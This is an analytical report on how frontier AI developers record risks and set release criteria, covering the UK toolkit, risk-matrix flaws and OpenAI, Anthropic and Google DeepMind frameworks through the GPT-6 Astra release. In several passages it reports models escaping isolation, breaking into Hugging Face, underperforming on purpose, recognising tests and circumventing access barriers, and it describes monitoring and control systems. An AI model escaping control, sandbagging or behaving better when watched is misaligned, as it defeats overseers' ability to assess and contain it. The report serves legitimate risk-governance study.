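The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is a free, ready-made register for a single AI product or service, which it calls an "AI solution". It is meant for public bodies that build, buy or use AI. Guidance and a long list of questions help a team find risks, a workbook records each risk, its assessment and its treatment, and a dashboard shows the overall risk profile. A team can keep using its existing register if it tracks risks, mitigations and owners well enough.

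The team scores each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and the workbook multiplies the two. The team then compares the risk with the organization's risk appetite, which the department's board should ideally have approved, and decides whether to avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk. The questions are practical, such as whether there is an incident response plan and what happens if a supplier's component fails, and they often concern the product more than the model.

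The toolkit barely covers catastrophic harm. Its questions include whether a solution could affect people's physical well-being or the safety of infrastructure, so a team could record such a risk. But its top impact level, "catastrophic", starts at a loss of £1 million or 24 hours of downtime, and its impact table has no measure of deaths. California's $1 billion threshold is hundreds of times higher than that £1 million. A two-day outage of a benefits website would get the same impact score, 5, as a cyberattack that killed thousands of people.

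Transferring a risk is also a poor fit. One of the toolkit's suggestions is to tell users that they rely on a system's outputs at their own risk. This may be reasonable for a drafting tool, but the victims of a cyberattack were not users and did not agree to bear the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) does not count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm.

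The toolkit can still suit a department that wants to introduce a chatbot, but a frontier developer using the workbook would need to replace its impact scale.

### How scores can hide a catastrophe

A new impact scale would not be enough if the workbook still multiplied the scores. Two hypothetical risks can illustrate the problem using the toolkit's scales, where "rare" means a probability below 5% and "likely" means 50–80%.

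| Risk | Probability | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | 4% | £2 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | £80 million |
| Faulty software updates | 60% | £300,000 | 4 × 4 = 16 | £180,000 |

The faulty updates score more than three times as high, although their expected loss is over 400 times smaller. A team that worked down the list by score would fix the updates first.

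The risk analyst Anthony Cox described this kind of problem in a 2008 critique of risk matrices, the colored grids that combine likelihood and impact in this way. As the blog Eight to Late (2009) explains, he found that ranking risks at random can be better than using the matrix when probability tends to fall as impact rises. A coin toss would put the infrastructure attack first half the time, but the scores never do. Catastrophic risks are most likely to follow this pattern, since the worst outcomes are usually the rarest.

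Scores also fail to show progress. If the team cut the probability of the infrastructure attack from 4% to 0.04%, the expected loss would fall from £80 million to £800,000, but the score would still be 5. It would also stay at 5 if a new jailbreak pushed the probability back up. The toolkit lets teams weight some risks more heavily, and multiplying the attack's score by four would rank it first. But the weighted score would be 20 at either probability, so the team still could not see whether its controls had worked.

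Matrices remain popular because they are simple, use familiar traffic-light colors, and appeal to people who have little or no data, as *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) acknowledges. But a team with little data can still write "between 0.01% and 5% a year, over £1 billion", which is no harder than choosing scores of 1 and 5 and keeps information that the scores lose. If managers insist on scores, the team could make each step on both scales a tenfold increase and add the two scores, which would rank risks roughly by expected loss.

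NVIDIA uses a more elaborate score, which Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, set out:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

The result runs from 1 to 64. The formula gives credit for early detection, which a simple matrix leaves out. But severity depends only on how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it starts, so a permanent injury to one person could score the same as a thousand deaths. Simkin and colleagues argue that the exact score for a single risk means little and that comparisons across models and types of risk are far more valuable. That makes it more serious to leave out the scale of the harm, because comparing an ordinary risk with a catastrophic one depends mainly on scale.

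### Risks that add up across products

Even a perfect entry for the coding agent would cover only that product. SaferAI's template has a related gap, because it uses the risk level of the company's riskiest model rather than the total risk from everything the company sells.

Suppose five products each have a residual risk of 0.002 catastrophes a year, and together they just meet the company's tolerance of 0.01. A register that recorded only the riskiest product would show 0.002. Now suppose all five rely on the same session monitor, and each product's risk would be ten times higher without it. If the monitor failed unnoticed for a month, each product would add about 0.0015 expected catastrophes, which might not alarm anyone looking at one product's register. Together they would add 0.0075, or three-quarters of the company's annual tolerance. The register has a field for shared controls so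 that someone can calculate this combined increase.

An attacker can also spread the work across products, for example using the chat assistant to study a target and the coding agent to write the attack software. Each product's monitoring might pick up only activity that looks harmless. The company would need a register entry for the whole pathway, owned by someone outside both product teams, and a way to link the attacker's accounts on the two products.

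Few companies appear to have anyone well placed to do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published frameworks of twelve companies and found that none had established a central function to coordinate all its AI risk management. The UK government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams, which would help reveal problems that many departments have in common. But the teams could not add up the risks from scores between 1 and 25. They would need probabilities, and losses measured in the same units.

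### Entries that go out of date

A register entry that someone checked yesterday looks the same as one that nobody has opened for a year. Safety engineers have long complained about such neglect. Feakins and colleagues cite the terms "shelf-ware", for safety cases that sit unread after approval, and "paper safety", for documents that merely confirm a decision already made. A register may be even more prone to neglect, because few people like updating it and a missed update has no immediate consequence.

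NVIDIA conducts periodic reviews and repeats an assessment after events such as a significant change to a component, a change in operating conditions, or a severe or frequent hazard. Incidents are another reason to update the register. OpenAI commits to finding the root cause of an AI safety incident and may hold a retrospective to deal with unfinished actions. A team could copy those actions into the register, with an owner and a date for each.

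Software can do some of the checking. If the coding agent's release system recorded which version each entry covered, it could mark the entry as out of date whenever the team changed the model or added a tool, and block the new version until the owner had reviewed the entry. Assumptions about the outside world are harder to check automatically. Software could detect that the estimate of 20 serious attempts a year had become wrong only if somebody had connected that estimate to the monitoring data.

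### Risks that belong to no list

A register can also be current and still omit an important risk. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026), Andrew Maynard calls the risks that companies' risk management is not organized to address "orphan risks." He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Four things seemed to determine whether a risk stayed in a framework that a company wrote for itself: how easily the company could measure it, how severe it was, how easily someone could audit it, and how much managing it would weaken the company's competitive position.

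Maynard discloses drafting the paper over two days of detailed work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then rewriting it for three days without the model. The argument rests on public, archived documents, so readers can check it regardless of how the paper was drafted.

The main example is persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework in 2025. The first version, in December 2023, had rated it on a scale from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity. After dropping it, OpenAI still had other rules on persuasion, but no published thresholds or promised responses. In May 2026, the company's document on legal compliance covered much of the same ground under the name "harmful manipulation". Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in between.

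A framework for mass-casualty risks would lose focus if it covered every harm, so OpenAI had a defensible reason for dropping persuasion. But dropping a risk from one list is a problem if no other list covers it. The documents also can't show how much work a company did on a risk internally, so they are better evidence of public commitments than of neglect.

The fields of a register can create orphans in the same way. A team that cannot measure a risk may be tempted to leave it out, because an empty row under risk indicators looks like unfinished work. It would be better to allow entries marked "no indicator yet" and make finding one the first action. OpenAI now does something similar for harmful manipulation, which it lists as a risk while calling its approach exploratory.

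### Evidence that developers keep registers

There is little public evidence that frontier developers keep registers like this one. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI and NVIDIA the highest scores for risk tracking, at 75%, followed by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta at 50%. But OpenAI's score is based on its investment in tests that show when a system has reached a capability threshold. Such tests could supply risk indicators for a register, but they are not one themselves. Their review covers published commitments, which may differ from what companies do internally.

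NVIDIA has published the closest thing to a product-level register. It collects hazards from incident databases, market data and consultations, and links each one to the parts of a product it could affect. Teams then estimate the risk before and after controls and record the results in each model's documentation. The template's one row covers hostile prompts that lead a model to produce disinformation. The risk score falls from 49 to 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. The row is probably an illustration, since 49 is not a possible score on NVIDIA's published scale (the nearest is 48). The template has no columns for an owner, a deadline or the person who accepted the remaining risk. NVIDIA stated in the same document that it was not then developing frontier models.

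Researchers have also paid the subject little attention. Ziosi and colleagues note that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and their survey of open problems leaves out recording, reporting and monitoring to keep its scope manageable. Campos and colleagues argue for registers by analogy with other industries but do not test whether teams that keep them have fewer accidents.

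Companies may well keep better registers than anyone outside can see. They have good reason not to publish them, since a current list of a product's unfixed weaknesses would be very useful to an attacker. An outside auditor could read a register in confidence and check a few entries against the product.

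## Criteria for releasing or holding back a product

The field for accepting the residual risk is still blank in the coding agent's register entry, and the decision is due on 5 March 2027. The team can prepare by writing its go/no-go criteria now. A go/no-go criterion is a condition, set in advance, that a product must meet before it can move to its next stage, for example from use by employees to sale. Like the test of a control, it needs a clear definition of failure. "None of 119 serious attempts gets past the controls" would work, as long as the team has agreed what to do if one succeeds.

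### Four kinds of criterion

Release criteria rest on four different claims. The examples in this table are invented.

| Claim | Criterion for the coding agent | If the agent does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is absent | With refusals removed and the best available tools, the agent completes none of ten full attacks on a defended practice network | The team treats the agent as capable |
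| The capability cannot be ruled out, so the company treats it as present | If testing is incomplete or the experts disagree on 1 February, the team puts in place every control that a capable agent would need | The launch waits for the controls |
| The controls are good enough | None of 119 serious attempts gets past the controls | The team fixes the weakness and restarts the count |
| The risk is acceptable for some users | After 60 clean tests, the team may sell to vetted customers among whom it expects at most ten serious attempts a year | Only employees use the agent |

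The simplest case for releasing a product is that it lacks a dangerous capability and so needs no controls for it, but this is becoming harder to show. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December of that year the company was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk.

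If a company treats a capability as present whenever nobody can rule it out, an inconclusive test leads to more protection, and the team doesn't have to show that the agent is dangerous before adding controls. The drawback is that the company may spend months building controls against an ability the model lacks. Similarly, if OpenAI can't overcome the problem of a model that may be deliberately underperforming on tests, its framework allows it to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

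Limited release lets a company start selling on weaker evidence. After sixty clean tests, up to 4.9% of attempts might still get past the coding agent's controls, which is too many if 20 groups a year make a serious attempt. With ten attempts a year, the agent would add at most 10 × 0.02 × 0.049 = 0.0098 catastrophes a year, just within the tolerance of 0.01. But the vetting would have to halve the number of attackers, and halving the number of customers might not do that, since attackers could be among the first to sign up.

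Each wider stage of release needs its own criterion, because a trial without a breach is weak evidence that the controls work. If there are ten attempts a year, a three-month trial would include two or three. Even if the controls let a quarter of attempts through, the trial would more likely than not end without a breach. The team should therefore widen access when it has completed the remaining tests, not simply because no breach has occurred.

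A company also needs a condition for withdrawing a product it has released. The tolerance can help set the deadline for fixing a failure before the product is withdrawn. If all its controls failed, the coding agent would add 0.4 catastrophes a year and use up a year's tolerance in about nine days. The team might decide to suspend the agent if it learns of a way past all the controls and cannot close it within three days. The team should decide this before launch, because customers will soon depend on the product and suspending it will then look much more expensive.

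OpenAI has applied such conditions to a model used inside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed, and the company withdrew their access. It restored limited access only after it had built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sessions.

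OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the other example, a rule for training and testing. When monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule is well designed because uncertainty leads to a pause. A product as busy as the coding agent could adopt it only if its monitor raised very few false alarms.

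### OpenAI's review procedure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides its review into two parts, one on the model's capabilities and one on its safeguards. To assess capabilities, staff run automated tests called Scalable Evaluations. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand that, if the model achieves it, suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff submit the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report.

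The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organizations. Deep dives cost far more than automated tests, but they can show whether those tests measure the right thing. The group also considers evidence other than the score, such as how sound the test was, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion.

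If the model has crossed a threshold, the group turns to the Safeguards Report. It considers the model's capability, the threat model, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already create. Three findings are then open to it:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends deployment.
- It wants more evidence about how well the safeguards work, and requests further tests.
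- It finds the safeguards insufficient, and recommends better ones or different conditions of deployment.

None of these is a permanent refusal. OpenAI asks the group to keep its requests as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk, so a product owner would usually get a list of things to do. After 60 clean tests, the group might ask the coding agent's owner for 59 more, or say that it would support a release to vetted customers in the meantime. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

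A model at the High capability level needs safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For each category of Critical capability, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI first had to deal with this requirement in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability in its Astra model.

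The main weakness of this procedure is that it sets no threshold for "sufficiently minimize". A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards do not state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is largely right, because two careful reviewers could both follow the procedure and still reach different findings from the coding agent's 60 clean tests.

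Under its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI scored each model's risk after mitigation as low, medium, high or critical, and could deploy only models that scored medium or below, as SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* reported at the time. But OpenAI now regards repeating capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place as a flawed way to assess those safeguards. The 2025 version calls for better evidence about each safeguard but no longer has the clear rule for judging the result.

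Employees and the public can check some of the reasoning. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasons, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations. For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact what it publishes.

### Changes at OpenAI in 2026

On 18 August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Some new requirements already applied. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, OpenAI vice president Amelia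 Glaese said that staff could not proceed with affected work until the work met them, however long that took.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early December. It still judged GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by the High and Critical thresholds when it released them in November, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Until the new framework comes out, anyone who wants to know OpenAI's release rules has to read the 2025 framework alongside several later announcements.

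One of these is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration because it is hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

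A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which step is weak. The coding agent's main claim might be that selling it to vetted customers adds at most 0.01 catastrophes a year. This depends on three claims: that there will be at most ten serious attempts, that the agent raises each group's chance of success by at most 2 percentage points, and that at most 4.9% of attempts get past the controls. The 60 clean tests support only the third claim, and the other two rest on estimates. A checklist of completed tests could have hidden that difference.

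OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A product team could still use at least one of them as a release criterion. OpenAI recommends tracking whether a model recognizes that it is in a test, and setting a level of recognition that blocks further progress. This would be useful for releases because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than it would with customers.

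OpenAI's research software also requires an approved safety case for every task in which a model acts as an agent. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system, Control Room, that can stop a research task within 35 seconds. The software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing an answer, and a Control Room failure during frontier research blocks all requests. Stopping a task therefore doesn't depend on a busy researcher remembering to do it. The software can check that someone approved the safety case, but not whether its argument is sound.

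In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it has less evidence about how the model behaves. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that employees can later give a model access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. At that stage, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment and on limits built into the surrounding system.

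The stages fit the problem better than a single review before launch, because several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before any release. The claims made at each stage also need testing. On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, despite OpenAI's network isolation. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the research environment, which tests the isolation much better than reading the network settings does.

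OpenAI has not published criteria for passing the stage reviews. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions. A product owner at another company could copy the three stages but would have to set their own criteria for each review.

### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's release rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to stop if a model reached a fixed threshold before the matching protections were ready. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause even if competitors did not pause. It gives more weight to risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its models is low, and to a public roadmap of safety goals. The policy still includes thresholds, some of which Anthropic has since changed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists new ones for automating AI research and for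 developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

The report's treatment of misalignment is close to a safety case. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and that the report's threat modeling is sufficient. Four lines of evidence support the claim about unknown misalignment, including experience with earlier models and an assessment of how the current ones behave. Two of the four support only the conclusion that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

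Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose severe misalignment started as an even chance, and each of four lines of evidence cut the odds to a third of their previous value. The chance would fall to about 1%. But if all four had the same blind spot, for example because the model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, they would count as one and the chance would still be 25%. Anthropic lists unexpectedly widespread test recognition among the report's limitations. A shared blind spot would be especially serious because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its backup, the other protections, would prevent a catastrophe from a severely misaligned model.

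Anthropic was already preparing for this style of argument in 2024, when it sketched safety cases for a hypothetical developer whose model might be able to cause a catastrophe and to undermine tests and monitoring. Such a developer couldn't rely on low test scores and would need an argument that still worked if the model was trying to deceive it.

The roadmap contains criteria that are more ordinary and have target dates. *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of completed or changed goals, gives a good example. In February 2026 the company set out to build a way of finding jailbreaks that would match everything the participants in its bug bounty could find. By October its automated system had beaten the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. Anthropic chose the comparison before it knew the result, which makes the result stronger evidence than a general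 report of progress.

The archive also contains a criterion that is loose because its exception would usually apply. A goal that Anthropic retired in October called for alignment audits of important models, but allowed temporary internal use before an audit was complete. Under the goal, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer "can (and usually will)" permit this, provided that Anthropic finishes the audit and seeks another approval within a reasonable time. This may be workable for a model with few permissions, but an agent can do damage on its first day of internal use.

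Google DeepMind puts more weight on the safety case as a condition of release. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds for early warning tests, meant to give notice before a model reaches a "critical capability level". If a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case, which a governance body must find adequate before general release. Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced abilities in AI research. The trigger for a review is fairly fixed, but the final decision is a judgment, much as at OpenAI.

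### The European rule on accepting risk

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a general no-go rule. A company that signs it may proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add protections, and assess the risks again before proceeding.

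To decide what is acceptable, the company defines measurable risk tiers based at least on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be a level the model has not reached, so that the company knows what would count as worse. The company must also include a safety margin for things such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, later improvements, and attackers who get around the protections. For the coding agent, a team might add this margin by halving the permitted share of successful attempts from 2.5% to 1.25%, which would raise the number of clean tests it needs from 119 to 239.

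The Code lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk, but the company has to justify it. A company could therefore set a lenient standard and comply with it, at least until the AI Office challenged its reasons. The Code is still an important improvement on a voluntary framework because it makes "not proceeding" the result of an unfavorable finding and applies the same rule to products already on sale.

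### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A release criterion can bind a company only if people can agree on what it requires. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the protections against misalignment that its framework required. If so, OpenAI may also have violated SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks.

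OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those protections only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful steps without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The framework gives some support to both readings. In its entry for High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment and does not mention autonomy. The risk column, however, describes a model that escapes OpenAI's safeguards "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework also calls for a misalignment report if a model is High in any tracked category, but this appears in the entry on long-range autonomy, which could imply that the model must have that ability too.

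The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because a reader would expect a condition on a requirement to appear in the requirement itself. But the disputed sentence concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, and for external release the same entry requires only protection against misuse. Whether OpenAI broke the rule would therefore depend partly on how widely its own staff were using the model.

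The strict reading would also have been fairly easy to satisfy if OpenAI was right about the model. The framework accepts a lack of autonomous capability as one of the claims that can show protection against misalignment, so OpenAI could have given the Safety Advisory Group a report making that claim, supported by test results. The practical question was whether the company had to make that argument formally or could treat the requirement as not applying. A company that is cautious about one capability because it can't rule it out should have a good reason for not treating the other the same way.

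A product team can check its release criteria for ambiguity before a launch depends on them. It could give each criterion and a few invented test results to two people who did not write it, and ask them separately whether the product may ship. If they disagree, the team should rewrite the criterion.

### Fixed criteria and judgment

Safety frameworks began with a preference for fixed criteria. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from 2023, suggested that companies be prepared to pause if they lacked the protections they had promised for a threshold. The argument for such criteria runs roughly as follows:

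1. People who decide on a release close to its launch date are under pressure to find the evidence good enough.
2. A condition written before the results arrive is harder to bend than a general standard applied afterwards.
3. Outsiders can compare a written condition with the results, but they cannot check a judgment whose reasons are private.
4. A company that wants its limits to hold, and wants others to trust them, should therefore decide by fixed criteria.

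Companies sometimes hold back a product despite commercial pressure to release it. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for reporting its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The Preparedness Framework sets no numerical bar for either, so the decision rested on judgment. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and having it persist when a task gets difficult. This case cannot show how often companies with similar doubts chose to release, since a company has no reason to announce that it nearly held a product back.

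Companies can also get around fixed criteria by replacing them. OpenAI dropped its 2023 rule about models scoring medium or below, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Both published the changes, so critics could object. A general standard can become weaker without outsiders noticing, so fixed criteria still have an advantage, though a smaller one.

A published criterion does little to help outsiders check a company if the company keeps the results secret, or if the criterion is as unclear as the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Still, the Midas Project could point to a sentence in that dispute, which made its complaint more specific than any complaint about a promise to use good judgment could have been.

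The case for judgment starts from the weaknesses of tests:

1. Tests miss some dangerous behavior and raise some false alarms.
2. Thresholds go out of date as models, tools and attackers change.
3. Experts who look at all the evidence can sometimes tell when either has happened.
4. The decision should therefore rest on their judgment and not on a score.

There is plenty of evidence for the first two premises. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. On thresholds, OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached a Critical level. It designated a model as Critical in September 2026, but it appears not to have published a new version of the framework by then. Anthropic had to change two of its thresholds within months of adopting version 3.

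The conclusion doesn't follow as easily. Experts who rely on a misleading test will be misled too, and a safety case built on that test will contain the same error, presented more clearly. Their judgment is an improvement when they have other information, such as records of how a model behaved in months of internal use. Old thresholds are a better reason to give each criterion an expiry date than to do without criteria.

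A company can get most of the benefit of both approaches by letting reviewers use their judgment to add requirements but not to waive them. The coding agent would have to pass its 119 tests, and reviewers could still hold it back if something else worried them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's current procedure is more flexible, because reviewers can decide that a high score does not mean the model crossed a capability threshold.

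A faulty test could then block a safe product, so the company would need a way to correct the criterion. But it could require someone outside the product team to approve the correction, publish the reason, and run the new test from the beginning. This would sometimes delay a harmless product by several weeks, which seems reasonable for a risk of mass casualties but would be excessive for most ordinary faults.

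### When a rival releases without comparable protections

A release criterion that nobody inside the company can waive may still have an exception for what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, sharing information to support that claim.

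The exception has a sensible rationale. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, strict controls on OpenAI's model may only send them to another product while inconveniencing honest customers. For example, if a rival sold an unprotected agent exactly as capable as the imagined coding agent, a blocked attacker could switch to it and lose almost nothing, so relaxing the controls would add little risk.

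The two products would rarely be equally capable. An attacker with access to both might succeed where either product alone would not have been enough. Some attackers would not know about the rival product or could not get access to it. The rival company might also fix its protections a month later, after OpenAI had already relaxed its own. To make the comparison at all, OpenAI would need good evidence about the other company's safeguards, and companies keep much of that evidence private.

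Repeated use of the exception could lower standards across the industry. Each company could stay slightly more protective than the least careful one and still end up with far weaker safeguards than it started with. If ten successive adjustments each raised the overall risk by 5%, which a company might not consider meaningful, the total increase would be 63%. The public acknowledgment helps because others could see the adjustments accumulate. A stricter version of the exception would measure every adjustment against the original level of risk and expire after a few months.

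A rival's careless release could also lead to the same result less visibly, because the Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models when it makes an ordinary finding about safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards could then look sufficient without anyone invoking the exception, and the three conditions would not apply. The framework does not specify how much weight the group should give this risk.

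On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that would make such exceptions less necessary. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before going further. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing its most capable models in September, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

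The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. Because perplexity describes only the model, it would not reflect a product's tools or permissions.

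## The release of GPT-6 Astra as a test of the criteria

OpenAI published four statements and a long system card in the four weeks between its first warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and the model's release. Outsiders can therefore follow the decision from start to finish and compare it with the framework in force at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI released Astra soon after the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved other OpenAI models. Those models were attempting ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the exercises are extremely hard. Hugging Face had no part in ExploitGym.

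Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI was also not monitoring the model that escaped, so its monitors had no chance to catch the attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Until then, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools. A product team can make the same mistake if it decides where to put a control by guessing what the model will do.

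OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the company's production safeguards would have prevented the incident. This is plausible, but the safeguards were off for the test, as they were in Anthropic's incidents.

### From first warning to release

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | Models under test break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then pauses certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks |
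| 6 August | In the evening, OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses Astra work that does not yet meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | It announces that it will revise the Preparedness Framework. Its largest planned training run is still on hold, while smaller ones continue |
| 28 August | It restarts a large training run |
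| 1 September | It confirms the Critical rating and states that Astra's safeguards are sufficient for release |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, not the halt that the framework prescribes for a Critical model. The training run that restarted on 28 August appears to have been for a future version of Astra, not the one released six days later. If so, OpenAI resumed work on a successor before it publicly confirmed that the existing model was Critical.

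### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company's security experts gave Astra a target, its source code and standard tools. The experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a web browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the browser's usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took Astra another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

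The security company Irregular got more mixed results. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model with a High rating. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A company that wanted to avoid the Critical rating could have used this evidence to argue against it. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI describes involved a browser and an operating system. OpenAI chose the more cautious interpretation, and it had started adding protections when it could not yet rule the capability out. Using judgment about an unclear threshold can therefore lead to a stricter decision as well as a looser one.

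### The evidence for release

OpenAI had to show that people could not easily misuse Astra and that the model would not attack anyone on its own initiative. Most of the tests OpenAI published compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in cyber jailbreak tests | 91.5% | 59% | The model alone, without the product's filters |
| Attempts on off-limits targets during very hard hacking tasks | 0% | 56% | Production safeguards off |
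| Attempts to get around a warning or an access barrier | 19% | 64% | Mostly low stakes, without the product's other protections |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 | Tasks taken from OpenAI employees' past work |
| Harmful or unauthorized outcomes in workplace tasks | 3.0% | 8.0% | Deliberately tricky tasks, with the default instructions on when to ask for approval |

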